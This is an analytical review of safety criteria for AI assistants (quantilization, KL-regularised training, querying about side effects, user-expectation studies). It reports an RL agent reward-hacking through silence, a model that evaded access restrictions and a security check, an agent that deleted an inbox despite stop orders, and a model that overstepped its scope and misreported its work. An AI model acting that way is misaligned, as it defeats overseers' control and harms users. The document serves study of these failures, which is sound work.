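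The AI draws, say, five samples from its prediction of what the user might do over the next hour, and takes the one it thinks will lead to the best later report. It shouldn't simply choose whatever makes the user most hopeful, because a drug might do that while making them worse at the task. If the user correctly believes that their own conduct has at most a 1% chance of disaster in that hour, the AI's choice has at most a 5% chance. In the other 95% of cases, the AI has probably done something better than the user would have. It takes over only when it can show that the gain outweighs the added risk, and then the process repeats.

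The short stretches matter because people mostly want help with tasks they would otherwise fail. If a user expects to fail in the end with probability 0.6, and $\varphi$ is 0.2, the bound on the AI's risk is 3, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. But the same user may be quite sure they won't fail in the next hour. Kosoy has since said that her first outline of the method wasn't entirely right and replaced it with a better one.

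### The price of imitation

A quantilizer can't do anything that its base distribution rules out, and it will almost never do anything that the distribution makes extremely unlikely. Keeping the top 1 per cent makes any action at most 100 times as likely, which lowers its surprisal by at most 6.6 bits. If the user has a one-in-a-trillion chance of thinking of some way to reorganise the disk, the quantilizer will use it at most once in ten billion attempts, however good it is. Kosoy accepts this limit for the sake of safety. In chess, she expects her method to play much better than the user but not as well as a program free to play any move.

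The guarantee also weakens with repetition, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an assistant made 10,000 independent decisions, each with the one in 10,000 risk worked out above, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. If the user made the same number of decisions alone, with a risk of one in a million each, the chance would be about 1 per cent.

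Quantilization is the best method only under certain assumptions, which *When to use quantilization* sets out. If the score can miss harms but not benefits, quantilization gives the best guaranteed result. If unseen harms are limited but unseen benefits are not, the assistant might as well choose the highest-scoring action. If both could be unlimited, only plain imitation of the person has any guarantee, because a quantilizer might keep the actions with hidden harms and discard those with hidden benefits. Freeing disk space fits the first case fairly well, since users lose files far more often than they gain a large benefit by accident. An open-ended assistant whose actions have lasting effects on many people is closer to the third case.

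### When the trusted person is only a prediction

Nobody has the user's true policy, so an assistant would have to use a prediction of what the user would do. How to train a quantilizer is also an open question, according to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter. But AI companies already use a related safeguard when they train language models. A company first trains a *base model* to predict text that people wrote. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the model to earn more reward, and penalises it for moving too far from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained system's probabilities for its actions and the base model's, the same measure that defines Bayesian surprise. If the base model gives an action a probability of zero, any system that might take that action receives an infinite penalty. The rule is roughly "don't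 do anything I wouldn't do", and Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that it can fail to restrain a capable agent when the "I" is only a prediction of what someone would do.

Suppose the user would never delete the old project folders, but a month of observation isn't enough to rule this out, so a model of the user gives deletion a probability of 0.005. An assistant that copies the model exactly is at zero distance from it, and the user's true policy is also very close to the model. Yet the assistant is infinitely far from the user, because it sometimes deletes the folders. An assistant allowed to be up to 8 bits from the model could even delete them every time, since that puts it only about 7.6 bits away, the surprisal of deletion under the model.

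In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has to give some credence to many things the person would never do, because it doesn't know enough to exclude them. An agent pursuing reward can find these possibilities and act on them. Cohen and colleagues then argue that behaviour earning nearly the maximum reward usually has a short description, such as "do whatever makes this number largest". They add that a good predictor should be especially reluctant to exclude simple behaviour, for the same reason that scientists prefer simple hypotheses. The worst behaviour may therefore be among the easiest for the agent to adopt.

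They prove a version of this for an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis about the person, the predictor also considers a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will start maximising the reward. Past data can't be used to distinguish the two, because the event has never happened. If adding the switch makes each program 20 bits longer, the twins keep about a millionth of the total weight. An agent can then wait for the event and maximise its reward afterwards, for a total penalty of about 20 bits.

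More data about the person doesn't help much. As the data grows, the simplest unprecedented event becomes more complex, but the proof shows that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still encounter new road conditions all the time.

### The silent teacher

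Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral, which was then nearly state of the art. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral. After each of the student's replies, another program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the base model, and the researchers limited how far the agent could move from it over a whole conversation to either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

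The agents learned to say nothing, because the student tended to be silent when the teacher was, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used many nats, because Mixtral gave them low probability. Later ones used very few, since Mixtral predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty turns and so more reward. With 10 nats, it couldn't keep the conversation completely silent, but it still used most of the 10 trying to.

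A budget of 10 nats limits an agent that always behaves in one way to behaviour with a probability of at least 1 in 22,000 under the base model. But Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations between real people would have a teacher who kept saying nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent had moved further from the people whose writing Mixtral learned from than it had from Mixtral. GPT-3.5, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat agent about 85 per cent of the time and better than the 20-nat agent about 89 per cent.

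In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of silent turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. A limit on the average departure per word would therefore miss the problem, because the agent departs once and benefits for the rest of the conversation.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a lot of reward, so the claim that high-reward behaviour tends to be simple remains untested. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little. They also say that both the model and the training were too weak to test the theorem itself, and a teacher that goes silent is hardly a catastrophe. Still, the result shows that an agent can find an act its predictor merely failed to exclude, and do it repeatedly.

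### A predictor that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor, described in an earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps every hypothesis about the person that remains plausible and assigns each action the *lowest* probability that any of those hypotheses gives it. Suppose the laptop assistant has two plausible hypotheses about what its user would do.

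| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Pessimistic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear caches and trash | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| List large files for review | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Move old photos to cloud storage | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete old project folders | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to only 0.90. With the remaining probability of 0.10, the predictor chooses no action and asks for help. An ordinary predictor that weighted the hypotheses equally would give the deletion a probability of 0.005, which an agent could exploit. The pessimistic predictor gives it a probability of zero, so no finite budget allows it. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

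If the true description of the user is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the true one, so an agent that stays close to the pessimistic predictor is at least as close to the user. The agent also asks less as it learns. The earlier paper proves that the cubed probabilities of asking, summed over infinitely many steps, have a finite total, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero.

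Nobody knows how to compute this predictor for a realistic task. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several models trained separately might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on that approximation where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same thing. Like quantilization, the method also gives up some of what a more capable system could achieve.

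Their argument also applies to any rule that lets an assistant do whatever is probable under a predictive model. The threshold rule is less vulnerable than a KL budget, because a threshold of 0.10 excludes an act with a probability of 0.005 however much reward it brings. But uncertainty about the user may still put a terrible act above the threshold. Suppose the assistant has two equally plausible models of what its user expects. In one, the user thinks there is a 0.24 probability that the assistant will delete the project folders, and in the other, zero. The average is 0.12, so the rule allows the deletion. An assistant that used the lower figure would check with the user first.

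The silent teacher shows another weakness. A predictive model bases its predictions on what has already happened, including the assistant's own behaviour. Once a few odd steps have got through, more of the same becomes probable, much as the user came to expect the assistant to empty the trash. A developer who adopts the threshold rule should therefore judge the whole plan against what the user expected at the start, and treat disagreement among plausible models as a reason to ask. This extends Cohen and colleagues' argument, which is about predicting what a person would do, not what a person expects an assistant to do.

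### Choosing which side effects to ask about

An assistant that asks whenever it is unsure needs a way to choose its questions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study an agent whose actions may have side effects that "negatively surprise" its user. They describe the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows that it may change some features (*free*) and must not change others (*locked*), but doesn't know whether it may change the rest (*unknown*). It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. The agent doesn't need to estimate how probable the user finds anything, so it can't exploit a stray belief. Here "surprise" means an unwelcome change that the user never permitted, so the method is also close to the authorisation view.

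In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Other routes go through a second door, and the robot must either move one of two boxes, which may hold something fragile, or take a longer way around them. The robot could ask about the carpet, three boxes and two closed doors, but some of the answers would make no difference.

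The robot finds the features worth asking about by first planning as if every unknown feature were free to change. That plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet matters. The robot then locks the carpet and plans again, which brings in the first box and the second door. It keeps locking different combinations of the features it has found until no new features turn up. One box and one door never appear in any plan, so the robot needn't ask about them.

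The robot may still have more questions than the user will tolerate, so Zhang, Durfee and Singh let it ask only once, about at most $k$ features. For each possible question, the robot calculates the question's *regret*, which is how much better another question of the same size could have turned out in the worst case. It then asks the question with the lowest regret.

Suppose the laptop assistant can free 3 gigabytes by clearing the caches, which it knows is allowed. It could instead free 15 by removing the duplicate music, 20 by moving the photos or 30 by deleting the project folders, but it can use only one of these options and ask about only one. If it asks about the folders and the user says no, the user might still have agreed to moving the photos, a regret of 20 − 3 = 17. If it asks about the music or the photos and the user says no, the user might have agreed to deleting the folders,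 a regret of 30 − 3 = 27. Asking about the folders has the smaller worst-case regret, so the assistant asks about them, although almost any user would refuse.

The question does no damage, but it wastes the assistant's one chance to ask. The assistant could choose a better question by estimating how likely the user is to say yes to each one. If the chance of a yes is 0.01 for the folders, 0.6 for the photos and 0.9 for the music, the expected gains over clearing the caches are 0.27, 10.2 and 10.8 gigabytes, so the assistant should ask about the music. Zhang, Durfee and Singh also tried a version that uses such probabilities. A wrong estimate there leads only to a poor question, because the assistant still needs a yes before it acts.

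In 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten randomly placed carpets, the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and found them faster. Its advantage over a simpler method that built up the question greedily was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten mattered. No people took part, so the tests did not measure whether users felt less surprised.

The method assumes that someone has listed the features and that the user's answer about one reveals nothing about another. It also treats permission as all or nothing, although Zhang, Durfee and Singh discuss features that an agent may change as long as it restores them in time. A robot might be allowed to open a door if it closes it before finishing. Similarly, an assistant might be allowed to move the photos to cloud storage if it restores them before the flight, but it would need to know when the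 flight leaves.

Their first method also assumed that the robot knew at least one safe way to finish the task. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, drops this assumption. The robot asks about as few side effects as it can before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

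## Do users object to what surprises them?

An assistant that can ask only a few questions should ask about the actions its user is most likely to object to. Surprise would be a good way to identify them if people nearly always objected to what they hadn't expected and seldom objected to what they had. The expectation and authorisation criteria would then stop mostly the same actions, so the choice between them would matter little in practice.

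The views predict different patterns of complaint. If surprise is the problem, users should object more to actions they thought less likely, and less to actions they have come to expect, even if they never agreed to them. If permission matters, a user who has complained three times about an assistant emptying the trash should object just as much the fourth time, and a user who gave permission shouldn't mind being surprised. If harm matters, users should object more the more they lose, whether or not they foresaw or permitted the loss.

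The informative cases, such as the emptied trash and the duplicate music library, are those where users expect something they don't want or would welcome something they didn't expect.

### What people expected of phone apps

*Expectation and Purpose* (Lin, Amini and colleagues, 2012) measured whether people expected certain app behaviour and how comfortable they were with it. The researchers used a program that tracks data inside a phone to find which of the 100 most downloaded Android apps used the phone's identification number, contact list, approximate location or precise location. This gave 134 pairs of an app and a kind of data. For each pair, about 20 people read the app's description and said whether they would expect the app to use that data. They then learned that it did, and rated their comfort on a scale from −2 to +2.

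Across the pairs, average comfort ratings tended to be higher when more people expected the access, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Only 5 per cent expected an app called Brightest Flashlight to use their approximate location, and the average comfort rating for this was −1.25. One participant who loved the app was thinking of deleting it after learning that it used their location.

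This strongly supports the expectation view, but the correlation is between averages. Suppose 10 per cent of people expect one app to read their contacts and everyone rates their comfort with this at −1, while 90 per cent expect another app to do so and everyone rates that at +1. Average comfort is higher for the app that more people expect to read their contacts, but for each app, the people who expected the access are no more comfortable with it than those who didn't. The threshold rule depends on one user's credence, so it requires expectation and comfort to be linked across individuals, not only across apps.

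Even the average ratings may depend on something besides surprise. Twenty per cent of people expected the song-recognition app Shazam to use their precise location, and the same share expected Ant Smasher to read their phone's identification number. The average ratings were −0.05 for Shazam and −1.13 for Ant Smasher. With 20 people per pair, some of that gap may be chance, but the gap is more than a quarter of the scale.

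The question "Would you expect it to access your precise location?" is also ambiguous. It can mean "Do you think it does?" or "Do you think it should?" Lin and colleagues intended the first meaning, because they were studying what people believe apps do. But one participant commented that games should never need a person's location, which is a normative expectation. If many participants answered the question in the second sense, their answers about expectation partly measured disapproval, which the study also measured separately.

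A second group of participants saw the same apps but also learned why each one used the data. This made people more comfortable on average with all four kinds of data. The largest change that Lin and colleagues describe was for a dictionary app that used approximate location. People who didn't know the reason rated it −0.83, and most of them guessed it was for advertising. People who knew that the app only looked up words popular nearby rated it +0.80.

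Both groups knew about the access when they rated it, so the difference came from the reason. Lin and colleagues add that even regular users of the dictionary might not expect such a minor feature. People can apparently be quite comfortable with something they would never have predicted. But for every kind of data, they were least comfortable when an app used it for advertising or market research, and telling them about this use beforehand didn't make it welcome.

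Someone who defends expectations as a limit could reply that looking up local words and selling advertisements are different strategies, even if both use the same location data. That is fair, but the assistant would again have to know which differences matter to the user.

Surprise may still be useful as a warning sign. Lin and colleagues designed a screen that showed what percentage of earlier users had been surprised by each thing an app accessed, with a warning symbol if it was more than half. They asked people whether they would recommend each of five apps to a friend. For a game called Toss It, 13 of 20 people who saw the new screen mentioned privacy, compared with 4 of 20 who saw Android's usual screen. For the music app Pandora, 3 of 20 did so with each screen. The new screen also gave the purpose of each access, so the difference for Toss It can't be attributed to the surprise figures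 alone.

### Ratings of AI agents

Research on AI agents more often measures comfort or permission than expectation. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), for example, asked people whether they would feel comfortable if their AI assistant automatically shared certain information on their behalf. In their study of apps, Lin and colleagues had people rate each action for both how likely they thought it was and how acceptable they found it. None of the four 2026 studies described below collects both ratings for each action, but each addresses part of the question.

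Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, come closest. They asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios in which an agent handled a task badly. Each person rated five of 23 kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced each one, thought it plausible or thought it implausible. Calling a failure implausible is a rough sign that the person considered it unlikely.

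On a five-point scale, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who found it plausible but hadn't experienced it, and 0.84 points less serious than people who found it implausible. The expectation view predicts this order, but most of the gap is between people who had experienced the failure and people who hadn't. Only 0.24 points separate the two groups without experience of it. Experience could lower the ratings for reasons other than expectation. People may have learned how to fix the problem, and Mittal and colleagues point out that people generally give more weight to a risk they read about than to the same risk when they live with it. Anyone who found these failures unbearable may also have stopped using agents, which would have kept them out of a study of frequent users.

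In a smaller study, users objected to something they had requested. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send messages, edit files and run commands. One task was to have the agent draft and send an email to a professor. The agent sent it without showing it to the student first. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task.

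Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning regret that an agent acted without authorisation even though it did the job competently. They distinguish it from *automation surprise*, a term from research on pilots who were confused when cockpit automation did something correct but unexpected. On their account, a person can fully understand what an agent did and still regret that it acted.

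The students' ratings suggest the same. After each task, they rated how well they had understood, before the agent acted, what it would do, and how much they wanted it to ask first.

| Task | Understood beforehand (1–5) | Wanted it to ask first (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline in a folder | 4.00 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.20 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.75 | 2.55 |
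| Check a file before submission | 3.70 | 2.40 |

The students found the email only slightly harder to foresee than the internship comparison, but they rated their wish to be asked more than two points higher for the email. Across tasks, the differences in understanding were not statistically significant, while those in the wish to be asked were very large. With 20 students and ratings of whole tasks, the study could have missed a real difference in foresight. Even so, surprise seems unlikely to explain most of the pattern.

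Permission doesn't fully explain it either, because the instruction included sending the email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought there should be a safeguard in case they wanted to add or remove something. The students evidently took the instruction to cover only an email they could read first. A supporter of authorisation could say that this was an implicit limit on the permission, while a supporter of expectations could say that the students expected the email but not the lack of a preview. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. This is closer to the view based on harm, though their study can't separate those two features.

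The same students were also surprised by something they didn't much mind. In the scheduling task, 8 of the 20 said they were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for. Some found this worrying, and one complained that the agent hadn't mentioned it. But the average rating for wanting to be asked first in that task was only 2.55. A short note afterwards might have satisfied most of them.

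Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, shows how much people's reactions to unrequested actions vary. In one part of the study, 34 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day and allowed or refused each of the 18 actions it proposed, seven of which went beyond the task.

| Unrequested action | Allowed by |
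|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Nearly everyone was happy to allow the airport call, which an assistant that kept strictly to the request would have skipped. So people don't object to an action merely because they didn't ask for it. But Yan didn't measure how likely participants thought each action was, and the call may also have been the easiest to foresee from an agent arranging a trip. The result is evidence against limiting an assistant to exactly what the user requested, but it doesn't show that users' expectations are a better guide to what they will allow.

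People's objections were also unstable, which is a problem for both views. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. A different group of these participants then set their own rules for the agent. In 56 cases, someone in this group had said "never" to an unrequested action but was later asked to approve it, because their rule for that category was to ask. They approved it in 24. Nothing real was at stake, and people may have reconsidered once they saw the details. But in those 24 cases, an assistant that relied on the user's earlier answer would have wrongly predicted their later decision.

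Some evidence suggests that setting a limit changes what people find acceptable. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), 30 participants compared an agent that gave incomplete help but respected the user's chosen level of involvement with one that gave better help but didn't. When the user had required approval before any action, participants preferred the agent that respected the user's choice in 68.3 per cent of comparisons. When the user had delegated everything, they preferred it in 15 per cent. The authorisation view explains this easily, but a user who insists on approval also expects the agent to ask, so the comparison can't separate the effect of permission from that of expectation.

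### Agents that went beyond their task

Incidents outside the laboratory are less controlled, but the people involved had something to lose. Yan describes a 2026 incident in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going after she told it to stop.

The agent's first deletions were wrong by every criterion, because the user didn't expect them, had effectively forbidden them, and was losing her messages. Once the agent had ignored her, she could hardly have been surprised by further deletions, but nobody would say that these were more acceptable than the first. So although surprise can explain why the incident was alarming, it can't explain why the agent should have stopped.

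A case from OpenAI shows that acting without permission is different from causing harm. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Researchers had it work on a public benchmark in which people compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results on GitHub.

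The researchers had forbidden this, and OpenAI had not expected it, because earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. Someone who had read the benchmark's instructions might have thought it more likely, but it would have been no more acceptable. The post helped other participants, who saw it before OpenAI closed it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. OpenAI nevertheless suspended access to the model after this and similar incidents. Sharing a useful method can't have been the harm that concerned OpenAI, but an agent that breaks out of its restrictions for a harmless purpose could also do so for a harmful one, and the researchers had told this agent not to.

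In another case, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised its actions to evade the check. It said so openly in its comments to the user, so anyone who read them would have known what was coming, but announcing an action isn't the same as getting permission for it. OpenAI also observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable when the outcome would not be, so a threshold applied to one step at a time can miss the problem.

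OpenAI then tested new safeguards by replaying some of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. A monitoring program reviewed each session as a whole for signs that the model was getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before and that it judged all the missed ones to be low in severity, but it doesn't publish the rates. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing resources and failed. OpenAI counted this as an unwanted action even though it did no harm. The monitor looks for breached limits, whether or not the breach would surprise anyone.

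The same standard contributed to OpenAI's decision, announced on 28 September 2026, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model tended to act beyond what it had been authorised to do without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

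By then, OpenAI knew about the tendency and could have warned users to expect it. A warning would have made the behaviour less surprising and so, by the expectation criterion alone, made the model more acceptable. The expectation view does explain well why the inaccurate reports are a fault, since they would have kept users from learning what to expect.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the task is complete. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A model that gives up early would do well on a test that counts only overstepping, so a developer has to measure both.

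### Harm that users have come to expect

Some unwanted behaviour is so common that users can predict it. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, 15 of the 17 people who rated agents' habit of agreeing with the user against the evidence had experienced it, as had 13 of the 16 who rated excessive flattery and apology. Users who have come to expect flattery would not be protected by a threshold rule, which blocks only behaviour they consider unlikely. Excessive flattery is still a failure when users expect it, and agreeing with a user who is wrong can do real damage.

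People also seem to play down problems they are used to. One participant described throwing away all of an agent's changes and redoing the work, but rated the failure only slightly serious. Another had to stop an agent that had overcomplicated a task, used none of its changes, and rated this not at all serious. Both said they would probably delegate again, which may be reasonable if the agent saved them more time than it wasted. But a low rating from someone used to a problem is weak evidence that the problem is small.

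Familiarity may also change people's moral view of a technology. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) examined how people's experience with an AI application affected how acceptable they found it. On average, 43.9 per cent of that effect went through the moral qualities they saw in the application. So people may object less to something familiar because they have decided it is less risky or dishonest than they had thought, rather than because it surprises them less.

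The most serious failures may never surprise anyone, because nobody notices them. Mittal and colleagues studied 23 kinds of failure and found that people generally thought the more serious ones were harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. Getting around security controls was rated the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, and only 5 of 17 people said they had experienced it. Some of the other 12 may have experienced it without knowing. The expectation criterion would still forbid getting around security controls unnoticed, but people can't report it in a survey about what has surprised them.

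### Welcome surprises

How often an agent does something unexpected that its user likes is much harder to find out, because people are unlikely to report it. If an assistant found a duplicate music library and freed twice the expected space, the user would probably not write a report about it. The GitHub post was welcome to the other competitors but not to the people in charge of the model, and the students' schedules were useful, though the extra file was not.

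The way researchers collect cases makes this worse. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described at least one failure. They left out success stories, which was reasonable for a study of failures, and they acknowledge that people are more likely to post about frustrating or unusual experiences. They also define a failure as agent behavior that departs from what the user expects. Their collection can therefore show how agents disappoint people, but not what share of surprises are disappointing.

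Suppose a user watches an assistant take 1,000 actions. The user is surprised by 100 of them and objects to 50, including 40 of the surprising ones. The user therefore doesn't object to the other 60 surprises. But if the user posts about every objection, 80 per cent of the posts will describe a surprise, and a reader might wrongly conclude that surprising people is nearly always a mistake.

People can also fail to complain about harm they expect. Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure before showing them any scenarios. None mentioned flattery, although most of those who later rated it had experienced it. If the user in the example posts about only 2 of the 10 expected actions they object to, about 95 per cent of their complaints will be about surprises.

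An assistant that checked in before every surprising action would ask this user 100 questions. It could prevent 40 of the 50 actions the user objects to, but would carry out the other 10 without asking. These figures are invented, but they fit the evidence from phone apps and agents reasonably well. Surprise is often a good reason to ask, but an assistant can't safely assume that the user will accept whatever doesn't surprise them. Researchers who wanted real figures would have to record, before each action, how likely the user thought it was and what the user had permitted, and then record what the user thought of it afterwards, even when it turned out well.

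## Can expectations be identified in principle?

Users would soon tire of being asked how likely they thought each of an assistant's actions was, so the assistant will mostly have to infer this from their behaviour. Even unlimited observation might not be enough, because behaviour depends on what people want as well as on what they believe.

### Two users who behave alike

Suppose a user can stop any action just as it begins, and does so when

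$$(1 - \text{credence}) \times \text{dislike} > 0.4$$

where dislike runs from 0 to 1. One user gave a credence of 0.5 to the assistant moving the old photos, and dislikes the move as much as possible, at 1. Another gave it a credence of 0 and dislikes it only moderately, at 0.5. The product is 0.5 for both, so both stop the move.

With a threshold of 0.10, the rule would let the assistant move the first user's photos without asking, but would make it check in with the second. The assistant can't tell from the stopped move which user it has, even if it sees the same thing happen again. Knowing exactly how strongly the user reacted wouldn't help either, because a reaction of 0.5 fits every credence from 0 to 0.5, each paired with a different dislike.

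A developer could separate expectation from dislike by controlling what users expect. The assistant could announce that it will pick one of four strategies at random, one of which is moving the photos. If the users believe this, both now have a credence of 0.25. The products are 0.75 and 0.375, so the first user stops the move and the second lets it happen. By varying the announced chance, the developer would find that the first user stops the move whenever the chance is below 0.6, and the second only when it is below 0.2. The developer could calculate the dislikes, 1 and 0.5, from those switching points. Even then, the fact that both users stopped the original move shows only that the first user's credence was below 0.6 and the second's below 0.2.

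*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the reverse procedure, for an AI agent whose aims are known. The agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. An experimenter varies how often the factor is present and notes the point at which the agent switches treatments. Since the agent wants a cure, that point reveals something about how effective it thinks each treatment is.

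Another way to measure a credence is to offer a bet. Suppose the laptop user is indifferent between two tickets, one that pays $4 if the assistant deletes the project folders and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to them either way, their credence in the deletion is 0.20. But losing the folders might leave them with a large bill for data recovery, making a dollar worth five times as much to them. Their indifference would then imply a credence of about 0.05. The threshold rule would allow the deletion at 0.20 and require a check-in at 0.05.

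*Belief identification by proxy* (2023) gives an example in which a researcher wants to know how likely a patient's wife thinks his recovery is. Money may be worth more or less to her depending on whether he recovers, so her bets don't reveal her belief. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that any credence strictly between 0 and 1 can explain any choices someone makes between bets, if one rescales how much the person values the payoffs in each case. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes finding the beliefs and finding the relative values as the same problem, since settling either would settle the other.

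Expectations are easier to identify when the person's aim is obvious. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring what people want and believe from their choices over time. In their example of tennis servers, researchers can treat the reward as known and so recover the servers' beliefs. People who use assistants seldom have a single, obvious aim.

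### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The example of the two users took for granted that people stop what they dislike, and that the formula describes when. A real assistant would know neither. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a *reward function* $R$, which scores what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias, so a user's credences would belong there. Even an observer who could predict the person's behaviour $\pi$ perfectly would know only that

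$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function satisfies this equation, given a suitable planner. Suppose a user always stops the assistant from deleting the project folders. They may want to keep the folders and be acting sensibly on that wish. But they might want nothing and be following a fixed routine, or want only to press "stop" at exactly the moments when they press it. They might also want the folders deleted and always do the opposite of what would achieve this. In the formula above, this last user's dislike is negative, and they stop an action when the product falls below −0.4.

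When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The fixed routine and the urge to press "stop" add almost nothing to that information, so they are among the simplest explanations. The explanation that the user longs to lose the folders is about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only two minus signs.

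The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the person's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for products. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They prove the claim about the reversed explanation, but the proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation was short.

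They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply these. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A developer could reasonably build in the assumption that people usually stop what they dislike, which would rule out the user who wants to lose the folders. But it wouldn't distinguish between the two users who stopped the photo move, because both disliked it.

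### Recovering beliefs by assuming the rest

Some researchers have inferred people's beliefs from their actions by holding everything else fixed. The most direct way to do this is to ask people what they were trying to do. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) describes an assistant that alters what its user sees so that the user forms more accurate beliefs. To predict the effect of an alteration, the assistant needs a model of how the user forms beliefs. After each attempt at a task, it asks the user what the task was, works out how a skilled person would have done it, and looks for beliefs that would make the user's actions seem nearly right.

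Twelve people tried the assistant on four tasks, two of which involved biases that it had to learn. In one of these, a spacecraft-landing game, it learned to exaggerate the tilt shown on the craft's dial, possibly because players tend to underestimate tilt. People did substantially better with its help on all four tasks. This is good evidence that the model was useful, but weaker evidence that it correctly represented what people believed. Reddy and colleagues checked the accuracy of beliefs only with simulated users, whose beliefs they could read directly.

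In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) treat odd behaviour as a sensible response to a bad memory. Their simulated user starts in a hallway, can look into a room to see an object, and must then walk to the end of the hallway and turn towards a matching object. The memory decay rate is the probability, at each step, that the user forgets what was in the room. A user with a perfect memory looks once and walks to the right place. At a rate of 0.7, the user forgets before the turn and goes back to check, and at a rate of 1, the user guesses without looking.

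An observing program estimates the decay rate and the user's current beliefs. It starts with 11 possible rates and, for each, simulates many versions of what the user might remember. After every action, it gives more weight to the versions that made the action likely. When the true rate was 0.4, the program at first could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because the two can lead to similar actions, but it eventually settled on 0.4. Across all the rates, its average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and was about 0.009 after 100 steps.

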